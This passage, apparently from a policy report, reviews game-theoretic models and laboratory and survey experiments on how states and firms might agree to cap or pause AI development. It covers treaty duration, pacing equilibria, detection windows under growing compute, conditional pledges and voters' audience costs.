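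Learning takes longer if results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which Koremenos calls noise. Suppose the parties' initial uncertainty about the division of gains has a variance of 1, and each year's result adds independent noise with a variance of v. With normally distributed errors, five years of results remove 5/(5 + v) of the initial variance, which is 83% when v = 1 and 20% when v = 20. Koremenos concludes that noise makes renegotiation less valuable. An AI cap would probably produce noisy results. If one state's developers fell behind, the cause might be the cap, a shortage of talent or a rival's discovery of a better algorithm, and five years might be too short to tell.

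Fixed terms also weaken enforcement near the end. If both states were certain that a five-round cap would never be renewed, neither would fear punishment in the last round, so both would race. Knowing this, they would have no reason to hold back in the fourth round either, and the whole agreement would unravel. It holds only if renewal is likely enough. Return to the game without shocks, with δ = 0.7, and suppose that each renewal has a probability q and that failure to renew leads to racing forever. Let W be what a new term is worth over and above racing. Then

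W = 2(1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴) + δ⁵qW,

and a state holds back in the last round if δqW is at least 2. This requires q to be about 0.47 or more. A five-year cap could therefore keep both states restrained to the end if they saw the odds of renewal as roughly even, but not if they thought it a long shot.

Battaglini and Harstad (2012), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, find that short agreements also discourage investment in green technology. In their model, a country that has invested can cut its emissions cheaply, so its partners have reason to ask more of it in the next negotiation. Countries therefore have less incentive to invest when a renegotiation is near, which economists call the hold-up problem. A long agreement postpones that negotiation and restores the incentive to invest.

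An incomplete treaty, which can't specify each country's investments, can attract more members than a complete one. A complete treaty would eliminate the hold-up problem among members, but most countries would stay outside and benefit from the others' efforts. Under an incomplete treaty, only a large coalition will commit to a long agreement. A country considering staying out must therefore expect the remaining members to settle for a short agreement, with less investment and more pollution. Because that would leave it worse off than joining, it joins.

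An AI agreement might have its own hold-up problem. A state whose developers found ways to get more value from AI models below the cap could expect its partner to demand a lower cap next time, so it might invest less in finding them. This is a reason for a longer term, while Koremenos's argument is a reason for a shorter one if the parties are unsure how the cap will affect them. Choosing a term with these formal models requires some idea of whether learning is worth more than the investments that a renegotiation would discourage. The result on participation applies less well to AI. It assumes a coalition that can shrink when one country stays out, but an agreement between two leading AI states would have no coalition left if either stayed out.

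In all these models of duration, governments want the agreement to work. Battaglini and Harstad (2020) drop that assumption in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, where incumbents negotiate with the next election in mind. Such incumbents tend to sign treaties that are larger than they would otherwise choose and weak, meaning that later governments might not fully implement them. Such a government might well agree to a strict permanent cap with no escape clause, because it would get the credit for signing and leave its successor to deal with the first shock.

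## Formal models of agreements to slow an AI race

The models borrowed from central banking and trade leave out two features of an AI race. A developer that takes too many risks may ruin its rival along with itself, and computing power keeps growing while an agreement is in force. Economists and philosophers have recently added these features, mostly in working papers from 2026.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

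*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits; otherwise there is no danger. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together.

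The firms are *pacing* if they both advance along the threshold at speed g. Whether they will do so depends on the hazard rate λ, the rate at which disaster arrives once they are above the threshold. Take the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, and suppose for simplicity that λ is the same however far above the threshold the firms are. A racing firm pulls ahead of a pacing one at speed ½, so each extra unit of capability takes 2 units of time and adds 2λ to the accumulated hazard. A firm that forgoes this unit alone gives up 2 in log profit. If both firms forgo it, each gives up only 1, because its rival's restraint is worth 1 to it. This produces three regions:

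- *Low hazard, λ below 0.5.* The danger avoided (2λ) is worth less than 1, so each firm prefers a race to mutual restraint. Either firm can secure the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does, so no agreement to pace forever can enforce itself.
- *Middle hazard, λ from 0.5 to 1.* Both firms prefer mutual pacing to a race, but a firm whose rival races anyway does best to race too. Pacing and racing are both equilibria.
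- *High hazard, λ above 1.* A firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times no longer is.

In general, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

The middle region resembles the assurance game, so an agreement can do the most good there. As in the repeated game, the threat to race forever after any breach is enough to sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that no other threat would extend the range of hazards over which pacing is sustainable. If the hazard is at or below the upper boundary, permanent pacing is sustainable only if each firm prefers it to permanent racing. Faster safety research, however, does extend the range. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

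If both firms are already far above the threshold, they keep racing even under strategies that would otherwise sustain pacing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long. If one firm is ahead, these strategies require it to make the first concession by letting its rival catch up.

Firms can also cooperate successfully without being safe. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which two firms take turns developing above the threshold and both earn more than they would by pacing. They count only the firms' lost profits as the harm from a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about losses to everyone else. The model also assumes that both firms know where the threshold is and how fast it moves, which no real developer knows.

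### When progress is hidden

The model so far assumes that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately, but in practice developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that rivals see only what has been deployed. A firm that breaks its promise can race for L before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but it never catches up because both firms have the same top speed.

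In the low region, no agreement to pace survives any lag in seeing each other's progress, while in the high region pacing survives every lag. Between these regions, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. With the numbers above and Fudenberg and Koh's discount rate of 3, this maximum is 0.61 units of time if λ = 0.9 and 0.09 if λ = 0.6. Firms that only slightly prefer pacing to racing therefore need to see each other's progress much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator working inside the company.

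An older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), recounted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), suggests that transparency can be harmful because developers who know too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety. This is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's result. In the older model, developers choose their level of safety once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model they can, and the prospect of a response keeps them pacing. Transparency is therefore safer as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one.

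### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two states that agree to pause capability research while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind the leader. The leader needs to know how much time it would have to respond if the follower secretly resumed capability research.

In Gan's model, the leader would have 12 months at the start of the pause before the follower caught up, twice the follower's lag. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, which means picking up methods the leader developed. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower has to close the rest of the gap through its own, slower research.

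The states' stock of chips grows during the pause, while the gap stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year because of diminishing returns. A secret programme that starts later has more compute and closes the same gap faster. The follower's catch-up time drops to 8.61 months after one year of compliance and 5.74 months after two, so a fixed inspection standard can become useless. Under a treaty that requires inspectors to detect cheating within a year, a programme that begins in month 12 could be detected ten months later. The inspectors would have met the standard, but the follower would already be ahead.

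Gan adds a game to work out when the pause breaks down. Each state can comply or secretly advance, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If both comply, each gets 2.5, and if both race, each gets 1. If one advances and its rival does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Both states pay for inspections, which discover a secret programme an average of m times per month. If inspectors discover the programme within the response window, w, the other state restarts its own and both get the racing payoff of 1.

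A cheater escapes discovery with probability e^(−mw), so cheating is worth 1 + 2.2e^(−mw). This is no more than the 2.5 from complying if

mw ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383,

which means that a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter. Monitoring costs each state 27m, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the amount it gains from cooperation over a race. So m can be at most 1.5/27 = 0.0556, and the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. The table shows what happens as the window shrinks.

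| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring | Better than a race (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 | No |

Gan calls cooperation *supportable* until month 18.9, when the window reaches 6.89 months. At month 24, the states could still deter cheating, but neither would find it worthwhile.

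In Gan's illustration, the last month in which cooperation is supportable moves from 18.9 to 25.5 if the states also commit to the same verified safety research. The research cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable through month 31.8. After that, a cheater would no longer have time to overtake before the scheduled restart at month 36, so the game stops applying, which does not mean that cooperation fails. If monitoring costs twice as much, the pause is never supportable. If a state needs two months to restart its own programme, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

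When rivals are closer in capability, there is less time to catch a cheater. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months if it cheats at the start of the pause. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either state would pay for at the baseline cost. If the two are also equal in capability, a cheater takes the lead immediately, and the time available to catch it depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. A pause between equals can be supported until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress to build, but it can't be supported at all if a decisive lead takes six months.

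The shrinking window is a more reliable result than any of these dates. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, and the other payoffs and costs are also illustrative. Deterrence in this game is weak, because a cheater would still succeed 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. The threat to respond may not be believable either. The risk of catastrophe from a race is 40% in the game but 80% in the AI development scenario from which Gan takes the catch-up times. At 80%, a state that discovers cheating would rather lose the race than join it. The threat works only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race survivable enough, and cooperation is then supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

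Gan's most questionable assumption is that a state loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced systems first. How soon the follower overtakes the leader matters only if even a temporary lead is dangerous, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

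### What this means for permanent and fixed-term pauses

If compute keeps growing, the catch-up time falls towards zero. Any permanent pause therefore eventually fails, unless monitoring keeps getting cheaper or cooperation more valuable. The permanent cap C would probably share this weakness, since it limits the size of a single training run and not the total number of chips. A state that broke the cap after ten years could have far more hardware than when it signed. A treaty that also froze the stock of chips would keep the catch-up time from shrinking, and one that only slowed the stock's growth would delay the failure.

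A fixed term helps in Gan's setting because a state that cheats near the end has too little time to overtake before the other side restarts anyway. The repeated games, where cooperation can unravel near the end, did not show this benefit. The follower is deterred until month 18.9, when it would need 6.89 months to overtake. On these numbers, a pause of up to about 25.8 months never leaves it both undeterred and with enough time. In a five-year pause, like one that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed, the dangerous period would last from month 18.9 until shortly before the end. Cheating late in a short pause may still benefit the follower a little by narrowing the gap, but Gan's game does not quantify that benefit.

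Renewing a pause does not restore the window it began with. If two states renewed a two-year pause with no development between terms, the second term would start with a window of 5.74 months, already below the 6.89 they need. Automatic renewal on the old terms would therefore be a mistake. Negotiators could instead include a timetable in the treaty for making inspections more frequent and shortening the permitted detection time. Such a treaty would be as rule-bound as the permanent cap, but its obligations would change on known dates.

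### Limits that adapt to new information

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) deals with changes that drafters can't predict and so can't build into a timetable. In its model, one regulator oversees one firm, and neither knows whether a technology is beneficial or harmful. They can learn by scaling it up, which is irreversible, or by waiting, which delays any benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator can use taxes, fixed caps or any other scheme of payments and limits.

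Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 1 a year to society. Otherwise it does harm worth 2 a year. The system would run for two years, and a test at the end of the first will show whether it is safe. Releasing it now is worth 2 × (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2) = −0.4 to society, whereas waiting and releasing it only if it passes is worth 0.6. A firm that receives all the benefit but bears a quarter of the harm would release it now, because it would get 0.8 from doing so and 0.6 from waiting. A permanent ban would prevent early release, but the regulator would want to lift it if the system passed the test. A first-year ban that is lifted if the system passes would also prevent early release, and the regulator would have no reason to change it later.

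Koh and Sanguanmoo call this kind of policy an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows then. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and any risk-loving preferences it might have. The proof depends on the firm being less cautious than the regulator. If the firm stops short of the cap, whatever made it hold back would have made the regulator hold back too, so society loses nothing. If the firm reaches the cap, the regulator gets the level it would have chosen.

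Other policies offer the same guarantee, but if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, only the adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent. After any sequence of events, the regulator could not switch to a policy that would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. The regulator therefore avoids the time-inconsistency problem that Kydland and Prescott identified, without having to bind itself. The choice between rules and discretion matters little here, because a regulator free to choose a new limit each year would choose the one that the rule prescribes.

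Two states could not copy this policy unchanged. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that someone enforces the cap, and their regulator has no rival and no reason to misread the evidence. Each state, however, would be tempted to favour whichever reading of the evidence let it move first. An international version would in effect be a triggered cap with many triggers, and would need the public evidence that any such cap needs.

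### When a safety promise and a deadline conflict

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a government may be unable to keep both a promise to its citizens to limit danger and a promise not to fall too far behind a rival. In the model, a regulator must choose a rule for one AI lab before it knows how productive safety research is. The first promise is a ceiling on the monthly hazard of catastrophe, and the second is that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late.

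In the example, the final model without any safety research would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all compute goes to safety research at Gan's baseline productivity, and the whole task takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 17.2/30 = 0.57 times as productive as the baseline, no rule can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline.

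That threshold is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the model. A feasible plan needs productivity of 0.69. Under this plan, the lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the original development path a year late. Because compute has quadrupled by then, the share needed for capability research falls from half of the total to an eighth, leaving the rest for safety research. At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% if the lab proceeds at full speed with baseline productivity. These risk estimates are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements.

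A government that can't rule out productivity below 0.57 should specify in its commitment whether the hazard ceiling or the schedule takes priority. Putting the ceiling first allows the delay to grow, while fixing shares of compute keeps the schedule but allows the hazard to vary. The choice matters more when a rival is racing, which this model leaves out. In the model with two states, Gan finds that a hazard ceiling on the leader alone lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%, ignoring the follower. If the follower races, the same ceiling raises the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage and lets an unrestrained follower catch up. A strict rule that works well under an agreement may therefore be worse than no rule when one state adopts it alone.

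### Who would make the promise at all

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a population of developers who race in pairs for a large prize. Safe development costs more and takes longer than unsafe development, which may end in a disaster. Developers tend to copy the most successful strategies, which therefore spread.

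Han and colleagues compare punishing all unsafe development with a voluntary scheme. In the voluntary scheme, two developers may pledge before each race to act safely. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and either the partner or an outside institution then punishes a developer that breaks it. Developers that refuse to pledge are not punished for taking risks. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, developers choose safety on their own when the risk of disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they would collectively do better by developing safely, but unsafe strategies spread. Below 33%, the risks are worth taking, and punishing everyone who takes them does harm. The voluntary scheme avoids that harm and produces more safety in the middle range than punishment alone.

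This supports contingent pledges with penalties for breaking them, but only if a disaster would wipe out the gains of the developer that took the risk and harm nobody outside the race, as the model assumes. That assumption explains why a 33% chance of disaster can seem acceptable. If a disaster would harm everyone, freedom to stay outside the scheme is much harder to defend.

Roussel and colleagues do include a shared catastrophe. Two states each choose once between a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost every domain, and a race in which the winner's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Let C be the cost of losing control, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and the outcome depends mostly on capability, their formulas imply the following:

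- If C is below 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise races.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

The catastrophe thus has to be only 1.6 times as bad as winning is good for a mutual moratorium to be stable. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the threshold falls to 0.8, so agreeing to share the benefits would make a moratorium easier to sustain. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead of 15%, the threshold rises to 2.9.

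When states are unequal and the front-runner would win a race 95% of the time, the front-runner prefers to pause even if its rival doesn't. The laggard will race against a paused front-runner unless C is above 3.9, because the pause is its best chance of winning. An agreement would then have to focus on holding back the laggard.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This is weak evidence about C. Polls show that people are worried, but they don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against strategic supremacy. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

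### Which results assume compliance

The models differ in whether they explain why anyone keeps a promise.

| Model | Players | Compliance | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Derived: a breach starts a race | Illustrative |
| Gan, on pauses | Two states | Derived for one review period, if inspectors report truthfully | Illustrative |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Derived in a game played once | Risk based on surveys, the rest illustrative |
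| Han and colleagues | Many developers, in pairs | Derived from imitation, if others see and punish breaches | Illustrative |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | One regulator, one firm | Assumed | None estimated |
| Gan, on ceilings and deadlines | One regulator, one lab | Assumed | Based on a forecasting group's judgements |

The five models from 2026 appear in working papers or preprints. Roussel and colleagues state that theirs has not been peer reviewed. Gan discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped derive and check the algebra and wrote the simulation code in both of Gan's papers. Gan takes responsibility for the results. Few outsiders have had time to check the mathematics, though it may well be right.

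Only the models that assume compliance deal with uncertainty about the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo show how a limit should change with news if the firm must obey it, while Fudenberg and Koh show when firms will restrain themselves if they already know the danger. None of the six models has two rivals that must learn how dangerous the technology is while deciding whether to keep their word, as two governments negotiating an AI agreement today must do.

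## Laboratory and survey experiments on conditional promises

The formal models assume that players calculate their gains and act accordingly. Experimenters observe what people do when money is at stake. Most of the relevant studies use a *public-goods game*, a prisoner's dilemma for several players. Each player can keep some money or put it into a common project that benefits everyone. Contributing makes the group richer and the contributor poorer, so people who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing.

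*What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) classified about half of their subjects as conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and a third as free-riders, who give nothing whatever others do. Later researchers replicated these findings. A conditional cooperator who expects others to give nothing will probably give nothing too, so a promise can change behaviour just by changing what people expect others to give.

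### Why "I will if you will" removes the fear of being exploited

Suppose the two states play the original prisoner's dilemma once, so neither can threaten future punishment. Each sends a sealed message to a neutral administrator. The administrator then makes as many states hold back as the messages allow. The table shows the first state's payoff.

| First state's message | Second state: "I will hold back" | Second state: "I will if you will" | Second state: "I will race" |
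|---|---|---|---|
| "I will hold back" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "I will if you will" | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| "I will race" | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The conditional promise is never worse than the unconditional one, and it is better if the other state races, so neither state has a reason to promise restraint unconditionally. Once both know this, racing loses its only advantage, the possible payoff of 5. The conditional promise now yields 3 or 1 and racing always yields 1, so both states make the conditional promise and hold back.

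This depends heavily on the administrator, who carries out both promises at once and ensures that a state keeps its promise of restraint. Suppose instead that a state can promise restraint and race in secret, and that its rival has probability d of finding out in time to race too. Cheating then yields 5 − 4d on average, so honesty is at least as good only if d is 1/2 or more. A state that expects its rival to cheat gets an average of d from the conditional promise, less than the 1 it would get by racing from the start. States therefore need verification to protect them against secret cheating, because a conditional promise protects them only against a rival that openly refuses.

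### Conditional pledges in groups of five

In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann (2015) tested conditional promises on 195 people, mainly students, in Heidelberg. In each of 20 periods, five players received 10 points each and either kept them or contributed them all. Every contribution gave 6 points to each of the five, including the contributor. A lone contributor got 6 points instead of 10, but if all five contributed, each got 30.

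In the ordinary version, players decided whether to contribute. In the conditional version, each player named a number k and agreed to contribute if at least k others did. A computer then chose the largest set of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions. If all five players set k at four, all contribute. If one of them refuses instead, nobody contributes and that player gets 10 points, compared with 34 for free-riding on four contributors in the ordinary version.

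With more than two players, the choice of condition matters. If four players each promise to contribute provided that three others do, the fifth can refuse and get 34 points while they get 24 each. None of the four gains by demanding more, because if the fifth still refuses, everyone falls back to 10. Conditions can also be too strict. Three players who each insist on three other contributors will contribute nothing if the remaining two refuse, although the three could have had 18 points each by contributing. States negotiating an AI cap would likewise have to choose how many others must join before it takes effect.

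Conditional pledges raised contributions in the experiment. When everyone knew everyone's payoffs, an average of 93% of players contributed in the last ten periods, compared with 60% in the ordinary game. In a second version, each player had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from the project and knew only their own payoffs. Among those who did stand to gain, the corresponding rates were 81% and 53%. Contributions declined over time in the ordinary game but not in the conditional one.

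At the end of the second version, some players tried to free-ride, and contributions in their groups collapsed. Strict conditions protect each player from exploitation by making everyone stop contributing together, but that means a mistake or a last-minute gamble can undo the whole arrangement. The rigid pact had the same problem in the two-state model with shocks.

Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, made the same comparison and found a result in the same direction. Their data may come from the same sessions, so the paper is hard to count as a replication. In a follow-up, Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, let players promise variable amounts, and conditional promises again raised contributions. With full information,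 almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning that no player could have done better without another doing worse. The research teams overlap, so independent replication would make these results more convincing.

### One number for everyone

Conditional promises can differ in what they promise as well as in their conditions. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) ran an experiment with 500 participants in Munich, who earned €19.91 on average. Groups of four negotiated for three minutes and then chose how much to contribute to a shared project. In the main treatments, players differed in wealth and in how much they gained from the project. Any player could stay out of the talks, and new groups formed after each of the five rounds.

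The groups negotiated in one of three ways. With *individual pledges*, each player decided how much to promise. With a *tailored deal*, players had to agree unanimously on how much each of them would contribute. With a *uniform minimum*, each player proposed a minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal bound every participant.

A rule that makes every participant contribute the lowest amount proposed can give the lowest proposer a reason to offer more, and it never requires anyone to contribute more than they proposed. Suppose each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player. A player who raises an individual pledge by one unit loses 0.6. Under the rule, if four players take part and the one with the lowest proposal raises it by one unit, all four contribute one more, so that player contributes 1 and gets back 1.6. With three participants the return is still 1.2, but with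 two it is only 0.8, and the incentive disappears.

Every column of figures in the table except the first shows results as a percentage of the level that would have been best for the group.

| What players negotiated | Players who joined the talks, with enforcement | Commitments, with enforcement | Contributions, with enforcement | Contributions, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pledges | 83% | 40% | 45% | 34% |
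| Tailored deal | 88% | 33% | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 82% | 73% | 83% | 52% |

Tailored deals failed mostly because players couldn't agree on one. Only 43% of those negotiations succeeded, but those that did reached 87% of the best level. Individual pledges needed no agreement, and the players made modest ones.

Comparing the columns shows that enforcement raised contributions by 31 percentage points under a uniform minimum, but by only 11 under individual pledges and 14 under tailored deals. Making a promise legally binding does little if each party has already chosen an undemanding one. Even without enforcement, the uniform minimum produced higher contributions than either alternative with enforcement. However, players broke their word under the unenforced uniform minimum, committing to 78% of the best level on average but contributing 52%.

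When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all four players identical, the uniform minimum lost its advantage over tailored deals (57% against 58%), since equal shares were an obvious deal. Both still beat individual pledges, at 41%. A single number seems to help most when parties are unequal and would otherwise argue over who should do more. The leading AI states are unequal, but they could also argue about what to count, since a uniform cap on the size of a training run would favour different states than a uniform cap on total computing power.

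The lowest-proposal rule also needs a way to leave out parties that want no restraint. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm in which everyone had to take part. The minimum rose towards the best level in about 60% of groups but stayed low in the other 40%, where one reluctant player could limit what everyone committed to. For this reason, Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest starting with a smaller club of major countries.

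### Students acting as diplomats

Hofmann and colleagues also made the comparison outside the laboratory, at six day-long conferences in Germany and Switzerland with 120 student delegates and 24 chairs. At each conference, two committees of ten delegates represented the same ten parties, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union. One committee set a nonbinding goal for cutting world emissions, and each party then chose its own binding cut. The other negotiated a single binding carbon price. Participants received a flat 20 euros or Swiss francs, regardless of how the talks went.

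The carbon price led to emission cuts of about 20%, averaged over targets for 2030, 2040 and 2050, compared with 5% for individual pledges. With only six pairs of committees, that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), but the difference for 2050 alone was statistically significant. More countries also supported the resolution under the common price (93% against 80%), which surprised Hofmann and colleagues. Delegates for Russia and Saudi Arabia had offered their votes in return for a lower price. Some of the extra participation therefore came from weakening the agreement, and the two committees planned similar emissions for 2030.

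This supports the Munich result only partly, and one author, Schmidt, worked on both studies. The comparison is also flawed because delegates negotiating the common price knew that a border tax would accompany it, which gave exporters a reason to join that the other committee's instructions did not include. The experiment can't separate the effect of the common commitment from that of the tax. An AI agreement might therefore need a similar incentive, such as members-only access to chips.

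### Pledges, reviews and an unknown danger point

The Paris climate agreement lets each country set its own pledge and relies on review by others to make the pledges ambitious. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested that idea on 195 students in Magdeburg in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*. Groups of five chose a collective target, made individual pledges and then contributed in two stages. The targets and pledges were not binding, but everyone could see them, along with all contributions.

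Each player had five poker chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Above 50, each extra chip lowered the probability of this "catastrophe" by two percentage points, until it reached zero at 100. A €1 chip contributed in that range therefore returned €0.45 to its owner and €2.25 to the group, so each player was better off keeping it.

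The players' incentives would change if they knew how many chips would prevent the catastrophe. Suppose the threshold were known to be 75 and each player planned to contribute fifteen chips, including all five cheap ones. Each would give up chips worth €10.50, but anyone who withheld even one would trigger the catastrophe and lose €20. Restraint could then be self-enforcing, as in the assurance game. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an earlier experiment in which groups usually avoided a catastrophe when they knew the threshold and usually failed when they didn't. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be had much less effect.

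This is a serious problem for AI agreements, because no government knows how much training compute is too much. A treaty can set a legal threshold, but states may still suspect that slightly exceeding it would be harmless. A binding agreement may help somewhat. Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014), in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*, found that groups facing an uncertain threshold contributed significantly more when they could hold a binding, unanimous vote than when each player contributed voluntarily.

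In the pledge-and-review experiment, players in some groups graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The reviews raised targets and pledges more clearly than contributions. Contributions rose most when players knew that a review would follow at the end. They were 19% higher than without review, which lowered the average probability of catastrophe from 84% to 62%, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.112). In at least one other laboratory version of pledge and review, the gains were clearer, perhaps because players could test without risk whether others were willing to cooperate.

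Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. Early contributions were a better guide than pledges. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had almost no members who gave five or fewer in the first stage, while the six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had 1.66 such members on average. When the other members of these six groups saw the low contributions, they cut their own.

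Players also graded themselves more favorably than their peers did. In the final review, they gave themselves an average of 2.4 and received 3.6 from their peers on the German school scale, where 1 is the best grade and 6 the worst. Under the discretionary cap, each state would judge its own compliance. If the two states judged themselves as the players did, each would think it had done its part and the other had fallen short.

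### Promises without the power to commit

Duffy and Heinemann (2021), in *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, had people play a repeated version of Barro and Gordon's monetary policy game in the laboratory. They compared the results under reputation with the efficient outcome that a bank could reach if it could commit itself, and concluded that reputation is a poor substitute for commitment. They also tested whether nonbinding announcements, greater transparency, and decisions by committee improved outcomes under discretion.

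Even where a repeated game makes cooperation possible, people have to start cooperating and trust one another to continue. This experiment suggests that they often won't if the promiser remains free to choose. It is less clear how far the result applies to two governments, each of which can respond to a breach by racing.

### From the laboratory to governments

The sums at stake in these games were small. Ten points in Reischmann's game were worth 25 cents, and the worst Barrett and Dannenberg's students could do was go home with nothing. A government deciding whether to restrain its AI developers might weigh military advantage against a catastrophe. It also answers to companies and voters, while a student in a laboratory usually decides alone.

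In some ways, cooperating is harder in the laboratory than among states. The students in Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment were anonymous and changed groups every round, so they could not build reputations or punish a particular cheater later. The leading AI states know each other and will keep dealing with each other, so they might keep their unenforced promises more reliably than the students did.

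The other differences mostly make cooperation look too easy. In Reischmann's conditional game and in Schmidt and Ockenfels's treatments with enforcement, a computer ensured that players kept their promises. Barrett and Dannenberg's players could break their pledges, but the group would see it. None of these designs let a player secretly defect while appearing to cooperate, which is what negotiators of a compute cap would fear most. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which promises people will make, and keep when others are watching, than about whether two states could trust each other over their data centres.

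### Do voters punish broken promises?

Fearon's account of tying hands depends on voters punishing leaders who go back on their word, a penalty political scientists call an *audience cost*. This cost is hard to observe in real crises because leaders who expect to be punished avoid promises they might break. Survey experiments avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story.

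In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) asked more than a thousand American adults about an imaginary invasion of one country by another. In one version, the president stays out, and in another, the president threatens to push the invader back and then does nothing. The invader succeeds either way, so any difference in opinion comes from the broken threat. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the version with the broken threat.

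In *Military Alliances and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2021) tested whether a formal commitment also affects what voters want their government to do. Americans were much more willing to defend a country under attack if they read that it was a U.S. ally. They worried about their country's reputation and felt a moral obligation to keep its word. The alliance made the biggest difference when intervention would be costly, the stakes for the United States were low, and the victim wasn't a democracy. The promise thus added the most support where other reasons for keeping it were weakest, which is encouraging for anyone who wants treaties to survive changed circumstances.

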